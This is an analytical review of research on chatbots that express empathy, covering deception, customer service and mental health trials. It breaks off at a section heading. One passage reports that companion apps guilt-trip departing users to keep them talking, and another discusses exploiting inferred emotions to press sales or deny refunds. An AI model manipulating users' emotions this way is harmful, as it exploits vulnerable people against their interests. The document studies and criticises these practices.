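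The same words can gain or lose value over a continuing relationship. "That sounds exhausting" might comfort a student on the first evening and annoy her on the tenth. People rating a single reply can't tell whether its writer will remember what she said, notice that she is getting worse or tell her when she has acted wrongly. Nor can they show how months of instant sympathy would affect her opinion of friends who answer late and sometimes get bored. But a chatbot that someone has used for a year might also comfort them more than a single reply would, because it has become familiar.

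### Arguments for and against simulated empathy

*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues in favour of AI that expresses empathy. It focuses on whether recipients feel understood and cared for, setting aside whether an AI can really feel empathy. It argues that AI expresses empathy well, without tiring or favouring an in-group. People may also tell a machine more because they are less afraid of being judged. If more people feel heard as a result, AI could reduce suffering where human sympathy is scarce.

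Inzlicht and colleagues base their claim that AI treats groups equally on their own informal tests of ChatGPT. Anvari and Wehbe (2026), in *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, cite research in which models' replies to Black users scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy than replies to other groups. Inzlicht and colleagues also list risks, including that people could come to find ordinary human sympathy inadequate, or that an AI could encourage someone to exploit a partner by validating the wish to do so. They consider it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without telling users what it is.

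Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI in medical care is "impossible, immoral, or both". They define clinical empathy as imagining what a particular moment is like for a particular patient, guided by one's own emotional response. When patients sense this attunement, they tell clinicians more, are more likely to follow treatment and cope better with bad news. An AI might identify emotions correctly, but it has no emotional response to guide it and no intention to help, so any good it does is accidental. Its expressions of sympathy also trigger responses in patients that evolved for dealing with other living beings, which the AI is not. They therefore call simulated empathy manipulative and the opposite of empathy.

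The medical evidence in this argument mostly concerns whether patients *perceive* their physician as empathetic. A convincing simulation might create the same perception and bring some of the same benefits. Montemayor and colleagues could answer that these benefits would come from misleading people, but then their case against simulated empathy would depend more on its being deceptive than on its being ineffective.

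The psychologist Anat Perry, a co-author of Rubin and colleagues' studies, objects for a different reason. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that human empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how committed the other person will be. A friend who spends an hour on the phone with the student has given her some evidence that he would also help her move house. On this view, sympathy stops providing such evidence when it takes little effort or is automated. In a 2026 talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry reported experiments in which the effort people saw in a human reply strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they felt.

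Wenger and colleagues' results support part of Perry's account. Participants rated replies that seemed to have taken more effort as more empathetic, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human replies. But participants also thought the AI had put in more effort, even though they knew it was an AI. Some may have answered as if a person had written the message. Perry's account better explains why people choose human replies than why they rate AI replies so highly.

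### Whether simulated empathy deceives users

The charge of deception can be set out in four premises:

1. The words "I'm sorry you're going through this" claim a feeling.
2. The system is not known to have that feeling.
3. The words lead the user to believe that it does.
4. That belief affects what the user discloses or decides.

If all four are true, the chatbot's maker is misleading the user about something that matters. Each can be challenged.

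"I'm sorry" is often a convention. Passengers who hear a recorded apology for a train delay don't think the machine feels sorry, and a customer service bot's "Sorry about that" is similar. Convention is a weaker defence for more personal wording, and it hardly covers "My heart aches for you", which has no conventional meaning separate from the feeling.

Uncertainty about whether a chatbot has feelings does little to justify having it claim them, because a speaker who claims something without good grounds can mislead people even if the claim happens to be true. For example, a shop that calls an untested cream "clinically proven" isn't excused by the chance that the cream works.

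The claim that users are led to believe a chatbot feels the empathy it expresses is more doubtful. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite research showing that people see AI as unable to truly feel or care. The label effect also suggests that people discount an AI's sympathy once they know its source. Inzlicht and colleagues compare chatbots to fiction, where people can be moved by a television character without thinking the character is real.

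However, people can know that a program feels nothing and still respond as if it did, as Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have done with ELIZA. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, participants who were told, correctly, that an AI had written the advice rated it 3.23 out of 5 on whether its author seemed to experience similar emotions or situations. Those told that a person had written the same texts rated them 3.34. Some participants were probably judging the style, but people who firmly rejected the idea of an AI with feelings would have given the AI a lower score.

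The belief's effect on what users do is harder to settle. Inzlicht and colleagues say that people disclose more to machines because machines don't judge them. If so, users who think of the chatbot as a feeling listener might disclose less. But Montemayor and colleagues present evidence that patients open up to physicians who seem attuned, which suggests the opposite. Beliefs about who or what wrote a piece of advice do seem to affect decisions. According to Festor and colleagues, participants in Reis, Reis and Kunde's *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) were less willing to follow medical advice if they thought an AI had even helped to write it. But none of these studies isolates the effect of believing that a chatbot has feelings.

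Another reply is that, even if all four premises are true, what matters is whether the recipient is helped. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares empathic AI to a placebo. A sugar pill can really relieve pain, but most people would still object to a doctor who called it a painkiller. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) argue that the recipient's attitude doesn't settle whether empathy has value, using the example of a parent's empathy for a child. The evidence that recipients are helped is also thin so far, since most of these studies ask people how they feel just after reading a message.

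The charge therefore seems weak against a brief apology from a service bot that says it is a bot. It is much stronger against a companion app that tells a grieving user it is heartbroken for her. It is strongest when users don't know they are talking to a machine. Even defenders of empathic AI agree with it in that case.

### Three hard cases

Few people would call a call-centre agent deceptive for reading "I'm so sorry to hear that" from a script without feeling sorry. This suggests that the phrase is an accepted convention, which should then also cover a chatbot. One difference is that the agent could drop the script if a caller started crying, and the caller may be counting on that. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025) blames working conditions for making doctors behave like robots, so an employer who thinks a chatbot sounds kinder than its staff should perhaps also look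 at their hours.

The second case is a therapist who feels nothing that day because she slept badly. She tells a client, "That must have been very hard", and means it as an accurate judgement. She listens, remembers last week's session and will call if he misses the next one. The client seems to get most of what he came for. Even Montemayor and colleagues allow for such a therapist, because they say that an empathiser doesn't need any particular conscious experience and should be attending to the other person. Compared with her, a chatbot mainly lacks attention, an intention to help and responsibility for the client. If we objected to the chatbot only because it lacks feelings, we would have to object to the therapist too, and we would miss these more important differences.

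A person who sends a message drafted by AI may still care a great deal about the recipient. In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that volunteers had used GPT-3 to help write messages to about 4,000 people. He said that recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, but that the approach stopped working once people learned a machine had helped. His announcement is weak evidence for both claims. Critics accused Koko of experimenting on people without their consent, and Morris replied that users had known about the feature. Inzlicht and colleagues cite a news report about Koko when they ask whether people would reject an AI's empathy once they knew its source, but leave the question open.

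Later experiments support Morris's impression. Reis and colleagues found that advice labelled as written by a person and an AI together seemed no more empathetic than advice labelled as written by an AI alone. Both scored about 0.27 standard deviations below advice labelled as human. Rubin and colleagues' participants also thought less of a "human" reply when they suspected, without being told, that an AI had helped, though Zhao's smaller replication did not clearly find this. However, the review *Human 2.0?* describes a randomised trial in which an AI's suggestions increased the empathy that people expressed towards those seeking support, especially among people who found empathy difficult to express. The trial found no sign that they became too reliant on the tool.

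If a Koko volunteer reads an AI draft, changes it and sends it because she agrees with it, the care it expresses can be genuine. But the recipient may overestimate how much effort she made, which according to Perry is part of what recipients value. The same applies when a broadband company's agents send AI drafts under their own names. Telling recipients about the drafts avoids deceiving them but may make the messages less comforting.

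### The therapeutic misconception

A disclaimer such as "I'm an AI and don't have feelings" does not correct some serious mistakes users make about chatbots. A user may know that a chatbot is a machine without feelings and still think that someone will notice if she stops writing, that her messages are as confidential as a therapy session, or that a professional checks the advice. These beliefs are forms of the therapeutic misconception.

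Warm language could encourage these beliefs. "I'm here for you" makes no false claim about feelings, but from a therapist it would imply that she will still be there next week. Anvari and Wehbe warn that people who trust a chatbot's sympathetic persona may reveal things without considering where the data goes. They suggest asking for consent again as a conversation becomes more intimate, since a user who agreed to the terms before discussing her sleep may feel differently before describing an assault. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* calls for a responsible professional to remain identifiable whenever advice requires clinical judgement. If there is no such person, the chatbot should say so plainly. A later section covers legal disclosure requirements.

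### Choosing the words

A designer can have the chatbot claim a feeling, name the user's feeling or only act on it. For the student who is paying her flatmate's rent, the three might look like this:

| Approach | Example | Objections it meets | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a feeling | "I'm heartbroken for you. I'm always here." | Few, even if users know it is an AI | It claims a feeling and implies a commitment |
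| Name the user's feeling | "It sounds as if you feel let down. Is that right?" | It claims no feeling and makes no promise | The guess may be wrong, and the user may still sense that someone cares |
| Only act on the feeling | "One thing is worth doing today. The rest can wait." | It claims no feeling and makes no promise | The user may not feel heard and can't see or correct the guess |

Naming the user's feeling is the best default for mental health support. It answers the main charge of deception, because the chatbot doesn't claim to share the feeling. It probably also loses little effect when users know they are talking to an AI, because replies that only showed understanding were the ones that kept almost all of their value when labelled as AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues attribute the high empathy ratings of AI replies partly to summarising what the person had said, asking for more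 detail and acknowledging their feelings, none of which requires the chatbot to claim feelings of its own. The chatbot should name the user's feeling tentatively, because it is only an inference.

Montemayor and colleagues would still call this approach a poor substitute for care, because the chatbot names a feeling without sharing it. Perry's point about commitment also applies to any sympathetic message that takes no effort to send. A designer can partly answer Perry by promising only what the service will do. For example, "You can write here at any time, but nobody reads these messages" is less comforting than "I'm always here", but the user can rely on it.

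In many customer service conversations, a chatbot can serve the customer well by acting on a feeling without mentioning it. An exhausted customer, for example, may want two steps instead of ten. Anvari and Wehbe propose something similar for mental health, an "empathy-neutral" interface that prioritises detecting a crisis over sounding compassionate. They rightly point out that therapists use empathy to challenge people as well as to comfort them. But they haven't tested such an interface, and a distressed person who gets only instructions may stop writing before the system detects that she is in danger.

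A chatbot rarely seems to need to claim a feeling of its own, though a short "I'm sorry" is reasonable where the convention is clear. A company can go further and apologise honestly in its own name, as in "We're sorry we charged you twice. That was our mistake." The company can accept responsibility this way whether or not its chatbot feels anything, and the customer can check whether the refund arrives.

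## Fitting the dialogue to customer service

Researchers disagree about whether a customer service chatbot should mention the customer's feelings, and two teams published opposite results in 2026.

Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang ran three experiments on chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, including some conversations with a live language model. According to the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions*, these messages often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their sense of control or oversteps a boundary. Customers then thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. The university's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) adds that the same empathy still helped when it came from a person. Part of the problem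 may therefore be the label effect.

In *Emotional artificial intelligence*, Rohden and Espartel (2026) found that empathetic chatbots seemed warmer and more competent and left people more satisfied. Their 579 participants (the paper's total of 643 seems to include a pretest) read a short exchange with a chatbot, imagined being the customer and rated their satisfaction out of five.

| Task | Participants | What the empathetic chatbot added | Satisfaction without it | Satisfaction with it |
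|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a parcel | 108 | "I hope to help you find your package" | 3.44 | 3.97 |
| Booking a restaurant | 185 | "I believe this will be the ideal atmosphere for a celebration" | 4.05 | 4.35 |
| Booking a hotel for an anniversary | 286 | "I believe the suite is a great choice to celebrate this moment" | 3.69 | 3.99 |

The gain was about 0.7 standard deviations for the parcel and 0.35 for each booking. Participants were also more willing to recommend the service. In the restaurant experiment, the added wording raised warmth ratings by 1.29 points but competence ratings by only 0.28.

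### Why the two teams disagree

The two teams tested different things. Rohden and Espartel's customers had no complaint, and two of the three were planning a celebration. Their chatbot didn't need to infer a feeling, and most people would call its extra sentences friendly rather than empathetic. Han, Yin and Zhang's customers had just experienced a service failure, and the chatbot told them what they were feeling. "I share your frustration" implies that the customer is frustrated and that the chatbot is too, and customers may object to either implication.

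The teams also used different formats, but this probably matters less, because written messages can provoke a backlash too. In *When customers know it's AI*, participants judged identical replies to routine and emotionally charged problems with a food delivery. They considered the AI competent in the routine cases, but its humanlike language put them off in the emotional ones, especially after they learned that an AI had written the replies.

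A service failure can't be the whole explanation either. In an earlier paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (2022), Han, Yin and Zhang distinguished a bad experience with a product from a failure by the chatbot itself. They found suggestive evidence that empathy about the product made the chatbot seem warmer and improved ratings, while empathy about the chatbot's own failure made it seem less competent and lowered ratings. *No Hard Feelings*, an experiment with a voice assistant, even describes empathy as protective when the interaction fails. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* describes research with more than 1,200 people in which a chatbot that validated people's anger about work reduced it. But those people were angry at someone else, whereas a customer may see the chatbot as part of the company that let her down.

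Sometimes empathy makes little difference. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants believed they were talking to an automated system, but a person was running it. Apologies and expressions of empathy seemed to have little effect on their mood, and a highly engaged style did barely better than a less engaged one.

The most plausible reading is that friendliness helps a little with ordinary tasks, but that naming a strong negative feeling is risky when the chatbot or its owner caused it. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied the task, the wording and the blame together. It still suggests that chatbots should, by default, acknowledge what happened without naming the customer's emotion. For example, a chatbot can show that it has understood by saying "Your engineer didn't come, and you'd taken the day off", without adding "I can feel how frustrated you are",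 which customers seem to resent.

### What customers expect and whom they blame

Cheerfulness has a similar problem. In an earlier project, *Bots with Feelings*, Han, Yin and Zhang tested chatbots that said they were "delighted" or "happy" to help and used more exclamation marks. *Cheerful chatbots don't necessarily improve customer service* (2022) describes their three experiments. In the first, 155 people sought help with an item missing from an order. Cheerfulness improved their ratings of a human agent but made no difference to their ratings of a bot.

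In the second experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook. The cheerful bot did better than the neutral one with people who wanted a personal relationship with the service and worse with those who wanted only a transaction. Mitchell (2023), writing in The Wall Street Journal, reports that average satisfaction in the latter group was 6.71 with the neutral bot and 6.28 with the cheerful one. The researchers asked about these preferences after the chat, so the bot's manner may have influenced some of the answers. A third experiment, with 177 students, supported the explanation in *Bots with Feelings* that cheerfulness has two opposing effects. It is contagious, but it also violates people's expectation that machines have no emotions.

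A chatbot's builder rarely knows what kind of relationship a customer wants. *Elaborate or Succinct* (2026) suggests programming chatbots to write fuller replies for long-standing customers and shorter ones for purely transactional contacts. In its three experiments, customers preferred fuller replies on average, but those who wanted only an exchange preferred succinct ones. A fuller reply can add information, warmth or both, so a chatbot can explain exactly what will happen next without sounding enthusiastic. The customer's messages are a better guide than a guess about personality, since someone who writes "order 5521, not arrived" probably wants a delivery date.

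Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) found in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* that angry customers were less satisfied when the chatbot seemed human. They attribute this to the high expectations that such a chatbot creates and then fails to meet. A builder could therefore leave the chatbot's human name and photograph off a complaints page, even if customers like them elsewhere on the site.

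After a failure, the best message also depends on who seems responsible. *Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution* (Haupt, Rozumowski and colleagues, 2023) compared a chatbot that asked the customer for understanding with one that proposed a solution. For example, the first might say, "I'm still learning, so please bear with me," and the second, "Try entering the number without spaces." Asking for understanding made the chatbot seem warmer, and proposing a solution made it seem more competent. *The feeling skills gap* (Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking for understanding worked better when customers blamed the chatbot or it had failed twice, and proposing a solution worked better when customers blamed themselves.

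Haupt and colleagues' chatbot asked customers for empathy and didn't offer any, so this doesn't show that chatbots should sympathise more after repeated failures. Asking for patience admits a fault, which may be why it worked when the chatbot was to blame, whereas sympathising with a customer over one's own mistake can sound evasive. But these results concern a chatbot that misunderstands people, and a company whose refund is weeks late would be unwise to ask for more patience.

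The effect of compensation seems to depend much less on whether a person or an AI delivers it. In three experiments by Carrilho and colleagues, voice-driven AI made a company seem less attentive to its customers than a human agent did, but only when the task called for emotional skill. They also summarise a study by Zhu and colleagues in which an AI's apology satisfied people less than a person's, while financial compensation from either satisfied them equally. In another study they cite, by van der Goot and colleagues, customers cared more about getting help and a refund than about whether they were talking to a machine. In a third study, apologies and similar gestures from AI made customers more forgiving when they had time and less forgiving when they were in a hurry.

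### Evidence from working service desks

Most of these experiments used imagined problems, so their participants weren't actually waiting for money. The best field evidence comes from human agents who received AI suggestions. It shows how better-worded replies affect real customers, but not how customers would react to the same replies from a chatbot.

*Generative AI at work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covered 5,172 technical support agents, more than any of the other studies here. Agents with access to an AI assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and less skilled agents gained most. Customers were also more polite to agents with the assistant and asked for a manager less often. The study followed the tool's gradual introduction and did not randomly assign agents to it.

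Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Agents received an AI tool on different dates, and *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports checks that these dates were effectively random. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, agents with the tool replied 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, and empathy rose most. For a new agent, the tool was worth nearly five months of experience.

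However, the improvement depended on what the customer needed. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the AI helped agents find out why and suggest alternatives, and customers' messages became noticeably more positive. The mood of customers making repeat complaints barely improved. Many of them had recurring delivery problems, which an agent couldn't fix by writing a better message.

An experiment at Alibaba measured this gap between tone and outcome. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some of the company's human agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution at the start of a chat. Agents could use, edit or ignore its drafts. The chats were about orders on the shopping platform Taobao, including returns, refunds and repairs, and customers reached an agent only after a chatbot had failed to help. With the assistant,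 agents identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings, but their customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

After the assistant stopped making suggestions, agents continued to reply faster and took a larger part in the conversation, while customers sent shorter messages and fewer pictures. This probably saved customers effort, but customers who write less also have fewer chances to correct a wrong diagnosis. In Zhang and Narayandas's study, by contrast, AI led to more back-and-forth. The number of messages alone is therefore a poor measure of success.

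Alibaba's agents in the top fifth by earlier ratings received lower ratings when they had the assistant, and more of their customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted the agents' routines. These agents were handling several chats at once, and using the assistant led them to spend longer away from each one. Overreliance is a less likely explanation, because they used and trusted the drafts less than other agents did. A company that gives every agent the same tool could easily miss this harm if it looks only at average results.

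The evidence on chatbots working alone is weaker. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, but it didn't report a randomised comparison. A year later its chief executive said that the company's focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

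*Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (2021) reports a randomised experiment on real transactions, in which people selling used clothes to a retailer dealt with chatbots that were more or less humanlike. The more humanlike chatbots completed more sales on average, but they also made people more sensitive to the price offered. The researchers suggest that people start to judge fairness and negotiate when a chatbot seems human. Making a chatbot sound human may therefore be a bad way to get customers to accept a poor offer.

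### Why satisfaction scores can mislead

The Alibaba result matters to any company that judges its chatbot by the ratings customers give at the end of a chat. Customers can rate how the conversation felt, but they often can't yet know whether it solved their problem. A customer promised a refund in a kind message may give five stars, then discover ten days later that nobody sent the refund. Customers who abandon the chat in disgust may give no rating.

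Other common measures have their own gaps:

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat | The customer doesn't yet know whether the company will keep its promise | A second rating after the promised date |
| Repeat contacts within three days | A promise to pay in ten days can't fail within three, and some customers give up | Repeat contacts until well after the promised date, and formal complaints |
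| Chats closed without a person | Some customers wanted a person and couldn't reach one | Requests for a person and abandoned chats |
| Length of the chat | A quick wrong answer looks efficient | Answers that staff later had to correct |

The most useful measure is whether the company did what the customer needed by the date it gave. For refunds, the company can check this in its payment records without a survey.

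A company that wants to know whether an empathetic version resolves more problems should assign customers to the two versions at random. If 10% of customers normally return with the same problem, the trial needs about 13,500 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%. A change in ratings often shows up in a much smaller trial, so the company may be tempted to stop once ratings have gone up.

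### Using inferred feelings for profit

A company that knows a customer is in a hurry, grieving or lonely could put more pressure on them to buy, make cancelling harder or refuse refunds to people who seem unlikely to argue. Some versions of this have happened, while others are only plausible.

Companies can infer feelings for commercial purposes. In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser it could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state. The document is good evidence that Facebook could make such inferences, but not that anyone used them to sell anything.

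Some evidence also suggests that fitting a message to a person sells more. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues matched advertisements to personality traits inferred from Facebook likes. Matched versions received up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untargeted ones. Critics pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also targeted lasting traits such as extraversion, rather than temporary states such as grief or panic about a bill, in which people may decide badly.

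The clearest cases of emotional pressure by chatbots come from companion apps. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that when users said goodbye, several popular apps often tried to make them feel guilty for leaving or hinted that they would miss something. In experiments, such replies kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The apps only needed to recognise that someone was leaving, so even a crude inference can be enough to exploit people.

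Retaining customers is harder to judge. In Zhang and Narayandas's study, agents used AI to learn why people wanted to cancel, and the customers seemed happier as a result. But knowing those reasons would also help a company find the argument most likely to wear a customer down. One fair rule would be to let the chatbot make a single relevant offer and then cancel if the customer declines.

No published case seems to show a customer service chatbot basing prices on a customer's grief, selling to her because she seemed lonely, or refusing a refund because she sounded too tired to argue. This is only mildly reassuring, because customers can't see what others were offered, so such practices could go unnoticed.

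It is also unclear how much inference adds to persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That result alone doesn't show that the AI succeeded by working out what each donor felt. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) varied personalisation directly in conversations with almost 77,000 people and found a small effect, typically under one percentage point. Training and prompting the models to persuade mattered far more, and the more persuasive models were often less accurate. Both studies concern causes and politics, so a company that knows a customer's purchases and overdue bills might gain more from personalisation.

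For now, the more immediate danger seems to be a chatbot that argues well for whatever its owner wants. Builders can still guard against emotional manipulation with little effort. The part of the system that decides refunds, prices and retention offers should receive the facts of the case but no estimate of the customer's mood. A refund request should then get the same decision whether the customer sounds calm, angry, grieving or exhausted.

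### Handling a refund that is three weeks late

Suppose a customer writes, "My refund was due three weeks ago. I've asked twice, and my rent is due on Friday." She has told the system what she wants, so it has little reason to ask. She probably doubts the company's promises, since it has broken at least one. She may be angry, worried or both, but the system doesn't need to know which. It should treat the rent only as a reason to pay her quickly.

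The system should look at the payment records before it composes any sympathy, because the right reply depends on what went wrong:

| What the records show | What to fix first | What to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sent the refund | Send it by the fastest method | The mistake was the company's, and when the money will arrive |
| The payment failed because her card had expired | Collect new details through a secure form and pay again | Why it failed and the one thing she needs to do |
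| The company paid, but her bank shows nothing | Give her the payment reference and ask staff to trace it | When the money left and who is looking for it |
| Nobody has approved the refund | Pass it to someone who can decide that day | That it is still undecided, with no payment date until it is approved |

In the first case the reply could be: "Your £84 refund was due three weeks ago, and we never sent it. We're sorry. That was our mistake. We've now sent it by bank transfer, and it should reach you today. Your reference is 4471." This acknowledges the failure and apologises in the company's name, without telling her how she feels. The system should write it only after the payment software has confirmed the transfer, because if the transfer failed, the company would have broken a third promise to her.

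Some replies would be worse than a cold one. "I completely understand how stressful this must be" would probably irritate her if no payment followed. She can't pay rent with a £100 voucher, even though it might look more generous than £84 in cash. Making her choose between £60 today and the full £84 in ten days would exploit her deadline. If the company wants to compensate her for the delay, it should do so on top of the refund.

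After paying her, the company should find out why her two earlier contacts achieved nothing. Perhaps the chatbot recorded her request without sending it to the payments team, in which case other customers are waiting too. This kind of fault was behind the repeat complaints in Zhang and Narayandas's study. The system should also check on the promised day that the money has arrived, so she doesn't have to write a fourth time.

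She has already asked twice, so the system should be quick to involve a person. It should hand the conversation over if it can't send the payment itself, if the records contradict what she says, or if she asks for a person. It should also do so if she mentions something more serious than a late payment, such as having no money for food. If a refund exceeds the system's spending limit, it should transfer her rather than keep her talking while it looks for another answer.

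A poor handover can undo a good conversation. The agent should receive the amount, the missed date, the customer's earlier contacts and anything the chatbot has promised, so that the customer doesn't have to explain it all again. A label such as "angry customer" is less useful and may put the agent on the defensive. The agent's tone also matters. Carrilho and colleagues cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which customers were more likely to stay when the chatbot and the employee were similarly empathetic than when only one was warm.

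Zhang and Narayandas found that when a human agent using AI had taken over from a failed chatbot and replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood. It would be better for the agent to give her name and mention a detail that shows she has read the case than for the company to add an artificial delay, which would make someone with rent due on Friday wait unnecessarily.

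### What a wrong answer can cost

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book flights. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. This was wrong. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's reply, excluded trips that customers had already taken. Moffatt flew, applied in time and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay, and offered him a C$200 coupon.

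He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The link to the right page didn't excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

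The sum was small, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. But a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to every customer who asks, and the embarrassment hurt Air Canada far more than honouring the fare would have. The case also shows why a rating at the end of the chat is of little use. Moffatt got a quick and helpful-sounding answer, and would have had no reason to complain until the airline turned him down.

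The airline gave no details of how its chatbot worked, so the ruling isn't evidence about language models, but they could easily make the same mistake. Moffatt was a grieving customer with a question about a rule, and sadness increased the errors of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models more than any other emotion did. A builder should have the chatbot take fares, deadlines and refund terms from the current policy text, and retest those answers whenever the policy changes. If the chatbot gets one wrong, the company should honour what it told the customer where it can, and correct the answer before the next person asks.

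## Judging whether a mental health chatbot helps

A company can check its payment records to see whether a customer got her refund, but no such record shows whether a chatbot has made someone less depressed, so researchers have to ask people about their symptoms. Most use two questionnaires about the past two weeks, the PHQ-9 for depression (0 to 27 points) and the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21). Higher scores mean worse symptoms on both, and 10 is a common cut-off for clinically important symptoms.

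A lower anxiety score after a month with a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot helped. People often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have felt better a month later anyway. A 2026 trial, *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, compared young adults who received cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) from an AI or a peer counsellor with a group who received nothing. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Anxiety fell in both treatment groups, by 3.57 points on the GAD-7 with the peer counsellors, but neither group did significantly better than the people who received nothing.

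That analysis, called intention to treat, kept everyone in their original group, including people who dropped out. When the researchers counted only those who finished, the peer counsellors did do better than no treatment. Because excluding just three dropouts changed the result, that benefit is too fragile to rely on.

### What each comparison group rules out

How much a trial can prove depends largely on what the comparison group received:

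| Comparison group | What it rules out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Recovery over time and the effect of filling in questionnaires | Hope, attention, or disappointment at having to wait |
| Self-help book | Most of the effect of receiving information and something to do | Conversation, novelty and reminders |
| General-purpose chatbot | The effect of talking to any fluent AI about one's problems | Every way in which the two products differ |
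| Human therapy | Nothing in particular, but it shows how the chatbot compares with that therapy | The quality and amount of the therapy |
| The same chatbot without one feature | Everything except that feature | Chance |

Trials that compare a treatment with a waiting list tend to make the treatment look better than it is. Participants know which group they are in, and in these trials they usually rate their own symptoms. People given a new app may report milder symptoms because they hope it works, and people told to wait may put off finding other help.

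### How large a change a patient would notice

A large trial can detect a difference too small for patients to notice. Common estimates of the smallest change that matters to a patient are about 5 points on the PHQ-9 and 4 on the GAD-7. The paper on the peer counsellor trial, for example, describes a fall of 3.57 to 3.96 points in anxiety as at or near the threshold.

These thresholds describe a change in one person, so they are only a rough guide to the gap between two groups' averages. A gap of 2 points could mean that everyone improved by 2, which few would notice, or that half improved by 4 and the rest not at all. The thresholds also suit people with more severe symptoms. Someone who starts at 7 on the GAD-7 would have to cut their score by more than half to reach a threshold. Trials would be easier to interpret if researchers always reported how many people in each group improved by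 at least the threshold.

### Chatbots against a waiting list

The best-known trial of a chatbot built on a language model tested Therabot. Its developers at Dartmouth recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the others waited. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of an eating disorder.

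Those percentages include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot, so it is fairer to compare users with people on the waiting list. The trial's paper, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025), reports that after four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points among depressed users and by 2.6 among depressed people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2, so people on the waiting list had improved about half as much as users.

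The gap of 3.5 to 3.7 points is large for such trials, at more than 0.8 standard deviations, though it is below 5 points. Nobody in the trial received outpatient therapy, although the Dartmouth researchers compare the improvement with that from outpatient therapy. Clinicians monitored Therabot's replies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, so the result applies to a supervised chatbot. An unsupervised one might do worse.

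*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports less encouraging results from a trial that offered Wysa to patients in London waiting for therapy on the National Health Service. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points over 12 weeks with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since only 76 patients were randomised and 30 of them were lost to follow-up. Few patients may also take up such an offer, because only 99 of the 625 invited agreed to take part.

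### A chatbot against group therapy

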